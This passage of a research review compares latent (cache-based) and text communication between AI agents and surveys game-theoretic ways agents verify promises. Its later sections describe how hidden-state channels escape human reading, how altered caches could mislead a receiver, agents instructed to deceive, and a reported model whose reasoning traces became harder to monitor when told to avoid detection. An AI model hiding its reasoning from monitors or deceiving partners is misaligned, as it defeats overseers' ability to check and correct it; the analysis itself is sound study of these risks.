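The receiver did much better when it kept its own cache and could also attend to the sender's. It scored 55.5% with no training and 69.5% after Deng and colleagues trained a small adapter on its attention. With the adapter, it answered six more questions correctly than when it read the full passage, but that difference is within the range of chance, and the experiment was run once. The result supports only the claim that an added cache can match reading the full passage.

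For activations, the order was reversed.

| What the receiver gets | Replace the receiver's own | Add to the receiver's own |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache (share of all questions) | 0% | 69.5% |
| Activations (share of the questions it can answer from the full passage) | 74.2% | 43.8% |

It is misleading to equate the 74.2% with reading the source, as Deng and colleagues do, because the two results are percentages of different sets of questions. After reading the full passage, the receiver answered 74.2% of all 120 questions in the activation tests. With replaced activations, it answered 74.2% of that subset, or 56.7% of all the questions. Replacement therefore helped considerably, but less than reading the source. It also required knowing exactly where in the passage the answer was and which layer to change, which a working agent would not know.

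Transfer between different model families failed. With GPT-Neo as the sender and Qwen as the receiver, the best result with an added cache was 8.0%, compared with 8.5% when the sender's passage didn't contain the answer. Transfer also worked poorly between some versions of the same model. Deng and colleagues trained an adapter on a pool of caches from the receiver's own model, then tried it with three differently trained versions of that model. The version trained to follow instructions worked as well as an exact copy, with 55% of answers right. The versions specialised in code and mathematics got 13% and 10% right.

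A shared pool of caches also becomes harder to search as it grows. With eight senders, only one of which had seen the answer, an untrained receiver's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 7%. The trained receiver still reached 39.5%, but it scored about 23% even when none of the senders had seen the answer.

### Training a receiver to read another model

Systems with much more training have overcome some of these limits. Chen and colleagues train a translator for each pair of models. The translator pairs layers at similar depths, converts each group of keys and values separately, and learns how much weight to give each group. In the first stage of training, both models read the same text, and the translator learns to turn the sender's cache into the receiver's. In the second, it learns to produce caches that lead the receiver to correct answers.

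The experiments covered six pairings of Qwen3 models on six benchmarks. When only the sender saw the question, the receiver scored 82–91% on GSM8K with a translated cache and 19–57% with text messages. When both saw the question, the translated cache did better than text on the three benchmarks used in training, including by 6 to 22 points on MATH-500. Text was usually better on two of the other three.

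The method also worked from a Mistral model to a Qwen model, whereas Deng and colleagues' transfer between families had collapsed. Deng and colleagues had fitted a fixed conversion between their two models on 40 passages, while Chen and colleagues trained their translators for the six Qwen3 pairings for 30,000 steps in the first stage alone. Chen and colleagues' receivers could also work from approximate caches without seeing the question. A collapse like Deng and colleagues' therefore reflects light training rather than a barrier between families. But each new pair of models needs its own translator, and when the Qwen model relied entirely on Mistral's cache, exchanging text worked better on all three benchmarks outside the training set.

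Training an interface creates a different problem, because the training can improve the receiver regardless of what the sender contributes. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, found that C2C raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 15.44 points, and that all but 0.42 points of this gain remained when the message came from a different question. Across senders of different sizes, an increase of about 30 points in the sender's own accuracy came with an increase of only 3.5 points in the accuracy of the combined system.

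In Draft-KV, a system proposed by Wu and colleagues, the sender first writes a draft answer, and the receiver gets the keys and values for the draft instead of those for the question. Training starts by having the receiver reproduce a text from the sender's cache alone. Later it also includes messages from the wrong question and penalises any that leave the receiver worse off than getting no message.

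This time the content of the messages mattered. On MMLU-Redux, a test of academic knowledge, a receiver with half a billion parameters scored 37% alone, 78% with messages from a model sixteen times its size, and 36% with messages from other questions. With a sender of roughly its size, it scored 46%.

Draft-KV is more useful when neither model could answer alone than when a user could just take the larger model's answer. Wu and colleagues also divided the evidence for some questions between two models, and report that the combination can then do better than either model alone.

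Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, reduce how much of the cache is sent by having the receiver first send a short description of what it needs. The sender uses this description to select part of its cache. On FanOutQA, where agents have to gather facts from many documents, this removed 75% of the material, raised accuracy by 14.7 points compared with exchanging text, and made tasks finish about three times as fast. The sender knows from the description what it can leave out, whereas an agent sending summaries often has to guess.

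### Whether text had a fair trial

Most of the large gains over text come from comparing a trained latent channel with a receiver that had no training in reading text messages. Chen and colleagues' three-agent test shows how much this difference in training could matter. Two agents each read one of the documents needed to answer a question, without seeing the question. A third agent then received the question and had to combine what the other two had read.

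| What the third agent received | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| The complete documents as text messages from the other two | 23.8% |
| The question and all the documents in a single prompt | 35.9% |
| Translated caches | 56.0% |

The first two rows contain the same documents in words, yet they differ by 12 points. No fact was missing from the messages, so something about the presentation must have made the difference. In the terms used for failed coordination, this is unused information. Missing facts can't explain the third row's 20-point lead over the second either. Chen and colleagues trained the translator specifically for this task, so it could have learned to combine two sources and give the short answers that score well on the test. A text-reading agent trained on the same examples might have learned this too.

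The Draft-KV results raise the same question. The receiver did better with the sender's cache than with the same draft as text in 33 of 35 comparisons, by 5.85 points on average. Using the same draft keeps the sender's work constant. But the cache had an interface trained on science questions, while the receivers, some of them very small models, had to read the text without one.

Deng and colleagues' results suggest how much such training can contribute. Before training, their receiver did 11 points worse with an added cache than when it read the full passage. After training, it did about as well. They did not test a receiver trained on reading the passage.

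A fair trial would give text and hidden states the same training examples and the same requests from the receiver, and let the sender write as long a message as the task needed. It would also swap messages between questions in both channels, to check that the receiver used the content. Without such a test, the evidence that text makes agents less accurate is weak, but there is better evidence that it makes them slower. Chen and colleagues estimated that when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed its cache to a 4-billion-parameter one, the pair needed about a fifth as much computation as with text, partly because the sender didn't have to write anything.

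After reviewing 18 methods, Liu similarly concludes that the evidence does not show that latent channels are generally better than text. Liu thinks they make the most sense when the agents are compatible and transferring the state takes fewer resources than the reading and writing it replaces.

### What people can no longer check

Text messages between agents also leave a record that others can read. The researchers who sorted failures in *CooperBench* could tell that an agent had broken a promise because they could read the promise. Exchanging caches leaves no such record. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that one benefit of a shared language is that bystanders can read it, and that safety researchers have asked developers to keep models' reasoning in a language people can read.

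Other programs can extract some information from hidden states. In the four-agent system in *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a simple classifier identified almost perfectly which task the agents were working on and which role each one had. But people would need to extract much more to know what one agent told another. An agent could also send a text summary along with its cache. The summary could be inaccurate, much as a reasoning trace may misreport what determined an answer, and a reader couldn't easily check it against the cache.

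*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that hidden states may contain sensitive information even when people can't interpret them. The cache that LatentMAS passes on covers everything in the sender's prompt. A clinic that sends a text summary can leave out a patient's name, but it can't as easily remove the name from a cache, because the keys and values for later tokens also depend on it. This makes latent communication a poor fit for agents with different owners, who use protocols such as A2A to keep their agents' internal states separate.

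The receiver also relies on a message that nobody can inspect. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the receiver often followed facts from another example, so someone who altered a cache in transit could mislead the receiver without leaving a readable trace. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern that changes if anyone alters the cache. An intact watermark can provide some assurance that the cache arrived unaltered, but not that the sender's facts or reasoning were right.

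## Agents with different goals: checking a promise by reading code or reasoning

A watermark can show a receiver that nobody altered a message in transit, but not that the sender was honest. Most of the agents discussed so far had little reason to lie, because they wanted the same result as their partners. Agents that act for different companies may gain by misleading each other. A receiver then has to consider what the sender wants it to believe, and an honest sender needs a way to show that it is honest.

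### What a biased sender can say

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send, don't bind the sender and can't be checked. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information such messages can carry when the sender's and receiver's interests differ (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982).

Suppose an agent asks another company's scheduler for memory to run a job. The job needs between 0 and 100 gigabytes, every amount is equally likely, and only the agent knows the amount. The scheduler wants to allocate exactly what the job needs, while the agent wants 5 gigabytes more as a safety margin. Let *m* be the need and *y* the allocation, both in units of 100 gigabytes, so that the agent's bias *b* is 1/20. The payoffs of the scheduler and the agent are

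$$u_{\text{scheduler}} = -(y-m)^2, \qquad u_{\text{agent}} = -(y-m-b)^2$$

Exact reports can't work here. If the scheduler accepted every number, the agent would ask for 5 gigabytes more than the job needs. If the scheduler subtracted 5 from each request, the agent would ask for 10 more than the job needs.

The agent can still be believed if it uses broad categories. A scheduler that hears a category allocates the midpoint of its range. An agent whose need lies exactly on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between the two allocations, since otherwise agents near the boundary would gain by naming the wrong category. If the boundaries are $a_0, a_1, a_2$ and so on, this condition gives

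$$a_{i+1} - a_i = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b$$

Each category is therefore 4*b*, or 20 gigabytes, wider than the one below it. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) solve this case in a tutorial also called *Strategic Information Transmission* and find boundaries at 2/15 and 7/15.

| Message | The job needs | The scheduler allocates |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 13.3 GB | 6.7 GB |
| "Medium" | 13.3 to 46.7 GB | 30 GB |
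| "Large" | 46.7 to 100 GB | 73.3 GB |

A job that needs 13.3 gigabytes would ideally get 18.3, which is equally far from 6.7 and 30. Four categories are impossible because their widths would total more than 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 gigabytes.

The channel could carry any number to any precision, so the messages are coarse only because the agents' interests differ. With these three messages, the scheduler's root-mean-square error is 12.6 gigabytes. An agent that shared the scheduler's goal could reduce this error to 9.6 gigabytes with three equal categories, or to zero by stating the number.

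Smaller differences in interests allow more precise messages. A derivation in Dean's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) implies that *N* different messages are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. An agent that wanted 1 extra gigabyte could use seven categories, while one that wanted 25 or more could communicate nothing. Dickhaut and colleagues also consider a bias that grows with the amount needed. If the agent wants 3% more than the job requires, the two sides' interests nearly coincide for tiny jobs, so the categories there can be arbitrarily fine. But all jobs above about 71 gigabytes must share one message.

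The three categories aren't guaranteed either, because there is always another equilibrium in which the scheduler ignores every message and the agent has no reason to choose its words carefully. The words are also arbitrary, and Dean notes that the names of football teams would work as well. Agents with different interests therefore still need a convention, just as teammates do.

The agent also suffers from the scheduler's distrust. Its average loss with three categories is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could report the exact need and be believed. It would do better if the scheduler could check its reports, even though it would then never get its safety margin.

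Cheap talk works well when lying wouldn't benefit the speaker. In another of Dean's examples, villagers can hunt successfully only if everyone joins in. Each villager privately knows how much of a burden hunting would be for him, and for some the burden may outweigh the benefit. If they don't talk, nobody hunts. If they first say whether they are willing and then hunt only if everyone said yes, nobody gains from a false answer.

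### Promises written as programs

A promise to cooperate is less credible when the speaker would gain by breaking it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives an example in which two programmers each decide whether to let the other use their disk space. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse, or *defect*. If only one cooperates, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. If they played only once, both would promise to cooperate and then defect.

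Tennenholtz lets each player submit a program that can read the other's program before acting. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. He proposes a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one player submits it, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1.

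The same idea works in other games, including those with more than two players. The common program gives each player a part, and if one player submits something different, the others' programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any feasible outcome in which every player gets at least this minimum. The players still have to choose the same outcome and the same program, and two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

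Comparing text is a fragile way to recognise a partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment to the program, the two programs will defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. The Hanabi agents that could play only with partners from their own training run had the same problem.

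### Proving that a partner will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues instead study programs that reason about what a partner does. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit FairBot.

When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. It would be consistent for both to cooperate, and also for both to defect. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the question. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does, and write □ for "there is a proof that". The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of *A*, and the first cooperates if there is a proof of *B*. Therefore

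$$\Box A \to B \quad \text{and} \quad \Box B \to A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$$

If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, then both cooperate. The proof system can prove this from the two programs alone. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. The system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate, and each FairBot finds the proof it needs.

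The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written. Two FairBots in different programming languages will cooperate, and they can also use different axioms within certain limits.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 points when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and propose PrudentBot, which requires a second proof before it cooperates: that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator.

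These programs are hard to use in practice because searching through possible proofs takes far too long, as Barasz and colleagues acknowledge, and the partner's program may be difficult to analyse. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless to verify an opponent's arbitrary program. He recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the three most successful ignored it and played at random.

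### Running a partner instead of understanding it

A program could also run its partner's program and see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With a small probability ε, his agent cooperates without looking at its partner. Otherwise, it simulates the partner playing against it and copies what the partner does.

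When two such agents meet, each starts a chain of simulations. At every level, the simulated program has a probability ε of cooperating without running another simulation, which ends the chain. Each level above copies this choice, so both agents cooperate. With ε = 0.05, a chain has 20 levels on average, and fewer than 1% of chains have more than 100.

A partner that always defects averages 1.2 points, from 5 points in 5% of games and 1 point in the rest. Cooperating would earn it 3. It can't defect in the real game and cooperate only in the simulation, because the program receives the same input both times. With these payoffs, defecting occasionally doesn't raise its average above 3 either, if ε is at most 1/3.

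This agent doesn't need to understand its partner's code at all. It only has to be able to run it.

| Program | With an exact copy | With a rewritten version of itself | With a program that always cooperates | With a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
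| Oesterheld's agent | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

Partners can cooperate even if they use different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that his agent and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that neither player could gain by switching to another program. Designers who have never communicated could therefore build agents that cooperate, provided each picks a program from this compatible group.

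Simulation becomes difficult with more than two players. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, an agent that simulates two others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those simulations does the same. With ε = 0.05, there would be more than 600 simulations at the tenth level alone, and the total keeps growing. The paper constructs programs that handle many more games, but also proves that simulation can't produce every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs can use shared random numbers.

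### Repeated play and reputation

Oesterheld compares his agent to *tit for tat*, a strategy for games that the same players repeat. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. His agent does the same, but the earlier rounds are simulated rather than played.

Agents that actually meet repeatedly can cooperate using only a record of what the partner did, without code or simulation. An agent that defects once against tit for tat gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then returns to cooperation, it loses 3 points in the next round because the partner defects in return. Defecting therefore brings no expected gain if the chance of another round is at least 2/3. This matches the limit on ε in Oesterheld's agent, where each level of simulation corresponds to one more round.

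An agent's past behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do when the stakes change. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round, and a partner that has been cheated once never cooperates again. An agent that cheats then loses an expected 18 points from future rounds. If it cares only about points, it will cooperate for years in deals where cheating would gain it 2, and then cheat in the first deal where it would gain 20. Until then, its record is identical to that of an agent that would never cheat.

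Reputation extends the same incentive to partners who meet only once, if later partners can find out how an agent treated earlier ones. This requires a record that everyone can see and identities that last, because an agent that can start again under a new name has little to lose by behaving badly. The agents must also agree on what counts as bad behaviour, which mattered in one of the recent experiments with language models.

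### Language models that read each other's strategies

Proof-based programs can analyse only a narrow class of partners, while a language model can read almost any code but may make mistakes. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models do this, using 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. The models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

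To make sure the models weren't relying on descriptive names, the researchers also removed the comments and class names, and in a third version they scrambled every name in the code. All the models in this table reasoned before answering.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
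| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models did almost as well without the names. They were less accurate with programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably do better, but even a 12% error rate is a problem when both agents have to recognise each other. If each agent correctly identifies a cooperative partner 88% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will do so in only 77% of games. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the models had to predict how a program treats a partner that never defects. An agent deciding whether to trust a program has to predict how the program will treat the agent itself.

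In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs that played for them. Each program could read the other's code while it played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent then saw the results and its opponent's program and wrote a new program, ten times in all. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their own score. Others also had to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third group had instructions to deceive where it helped. The agents also played a grid game in which each could collect its own coins or take the other's.

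The first programs made the most use of their opponent's code, and later ones used it much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple versions of tit for tat, which react to the opponent's moves and never look at its code. But the agents still responded to the programs they had seen when they wrote new ones. Another model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one, so the experiment doesn't show that readable code is useless once there is a history. The games also had ten rounds, which gave the programs plenty of behaviour to react to. Single-round games would have better tested what reading code can add.

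Agents with deceptive instructions gained only moderately from cooperative ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to calculate which type of agent would spread if higher-scoring types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

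Glass replaces the code with plain language. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or takes everything. Each player has a written strategy, and the dictator's choice can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, as both dictator and recipient. Payoffs rise more slowly as a player gets richer, so the recipient gains about five times as much from a split as the dictator loses.

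The most successful strategy shared only with recipients that would share with it. Eight of the nine dictators shared with this strategy, compared with five for the strategy that always shares and one for the strategy that always takes. When the winning strategy was paired with itself, its reasoning was circular, as it is for two FairBots, because it would have been consistent for both copies to share or for both to take. The language model chose to share without needing a proof.

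Some strategies looked at how the recipient would treat others, which is close to judging by reputation. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to selfish players. Another refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Both rules protect cooperation, but they conflict because the first requires taking from an unconditional sharer, which the second punishes. The two strategies therefore took everything from each other, even though both shared with the most successful strategy.

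Glass argues that plain language reflects what agents can find out about each other in practice, since knowledge of a company or an AI system usually comes from a summary of an investigation. Such an investigation could reach the wrong result, but the text in his tournament always determines what the player does, because the language model applies the written strategy itself. The language models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment offered a similar guarantee, making their promises credible by handing the decision to a program that the opponent could read.

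Handing over the decision works when a short program can make it. Negotiating a supply contract involves too many possibilities for a short program, and the agent would have to make the decision itself. Its partner can't learn much by reading billions of model weights, so the obvious alternative is to read the model's reasoning trace.

### Whether a reasoning trace can replace code

An agent can rely on a partner's code because the code it reads is what produces the partner's action. But a model's internal state produces both its reasoning trace and its action, and the trace may leave out something that influenced the action or give a reason that didn't. Agents with a shared goal can still use a partner's reasoning to find mistakes in their own, even if the partner didn't reach its answer that way. An agent that wants to know whether a partner will keep a promise needs the actual reasons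 for the partner's actions.

A tester can check whether a trace is faithful by changing only one detail in the prompt. If the model's choice changes but its trace never mentions that detail, the trace has left out a reason that mattered. For example, a negotiating agent might accept an offer only when the prompt mentions a quarterly sales target, while its trace discusses only product quality. This test can reveal an omission, but it can't show that a trace is complete, because the tester can change only what it thinks of.

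Developers also measure *monitorability*, which is roughly how well a reader of a model's trace can detect behaviour they would want to know about. A trace can be incomplete and still be good enough for this. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reported that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its trace contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. The news site The Stack quotes the model's documentation, which describes the decrease as "substantial".

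The decrease matters more because OpenAI's researchers had argued for relying on traces. Gizmodo notes that several of them, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a 2025 paper that called monitoring reasoning traces valuable but "fragile". According to Fortune (2026), Astra also does some of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, though Pachocki and his colleagues said the first report of this caused undue alarm.

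OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, so they don't show that the model conceals its reasons in ordinary use. The company found no sign that Astra hides a second meaning in ordinary-looking text. In other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on reading traces, some of that drop could come from less informative traces rather than better behaviour.

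A model can therefore become more trustworthy while the evidence that it is trustworthy gets weaker. A partner at another company has even weaker evidence. OpenAI's monitors can read everything the model writes, whereas protocols such as A2A are designed to keep one company's agent from seeing another's reasoning.

Even a perfectly faithful trace would cover fewer situations than code. FairBot's code determines how it responds to every possible partner, while a trace describes how a model reached one decision in one situation, so a partner that wants to know what would have happened after a different offer has to guess. Timing is also a problem, because if each agent waits to read the other's finished reasoning before deciding, neither can decide. If one goes first and concludes that it will cooperate, the other can read this and defect. A program can avoid the problem by making its cooperation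 conditional on the other's, but a finished trace that ends in "I will cooperate" no longer contains a condition.

If an agent runs its partner, as Oesterheld's does, the partner's explanation doesn't have to be faithful, because the agent ignores it and copies what the partner does. In principle, this could work for language models if a neutral company hosted copies of both agents and let each run the other, so that neither owner had to reveal its model or instructions. But each copy would need everything that could affect the real agent's choice, including its memory and any private messages from its owner. With ε = 0.05, each decision would also take about 20 runs of a language model on average.

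### What hidden states can tell a partner

Interpretability tools examine a model's hidden states, so they don't depend on what the model writes. In the experiments on latent communication, simple classifiers recovered some facts from these states, such as an agent's task, its role or the concept in its message.

In those experiments, the researchers knew which answers were possible and had labelled examples of each. A partner would want to know something harder, such as whether an agent will hand over its half of the data after receiving the other half. Training a classifier for this would require many examples of similar agents keeping or breaking such promises. The classifier would still give only a probability based on past cases, whereas FairBot acts on a proof. Proving such a thing about a large language model is unrealistic, given how hard it already is to prove anything about an ordinary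 program that an opponent has written.

The action also depends on things that haven't happened yet. A language model's hidden states change with every word it reads, and the agent will read new messages before it has to deliver. Even if a tool correctly finds an intention to deliver today, the next message may change that intention.

The partner normally can't use these tools itself either, because they require access to the model's activations. It would have to ask the other agent's owner to run them and report the result. The owner has the same reasons to mislead as its agent, so the partner would have to decide whether to trust the owner. An independent auditor with access to the model could help, provided that both companies trust the auditor and the model it examines is the one that later acts.

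### Why honest reasoning doesn't bind an agent

Suppose two companies' agents agree to exchange customer data. Agent A reads agent B's reasoning trace, which faithfully shows B's decision to send its half in return, and A sends its half first. After A's data arrives, B's owner tells B to stop, and B sends nothing. A read the trace correctly and B did not lie, but nothing prevented B from changing its decision when its owner's instructions changed.

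Tennenholtz's players don't face this problem, because they can't replace their programs after reading the other's. They are protected partly because the code is readable and partly because it is fixed. A company could prevent changes to a language model agent in a similar way by running the exchange with the agent's model, instructions and memory on a computer that neither side controls. Publishing the agent's reasoning would not have the same effect, since the owner could still change its instructions afterwards.

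Other arrangements remove the need to predict what B will do. The agents could send their data to a third party that releases both halves together. They could also make the promise a public commitment, as in Singh's proposal for what messages mean, and attach a penalty for breaking it. The penalty deters B only if B's owner would lose more from it than they would gain from B withholding the data, and if someone can show that the data never arrived.

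If no third party is available, the agents can divide the exchange into a hundred small parts and take turns. Each agent sends its next part only after receiving its partner's previous one. B's owner might still stop the exchange near the end, when there is little left to lose, but A would then be missing only one or two parts.
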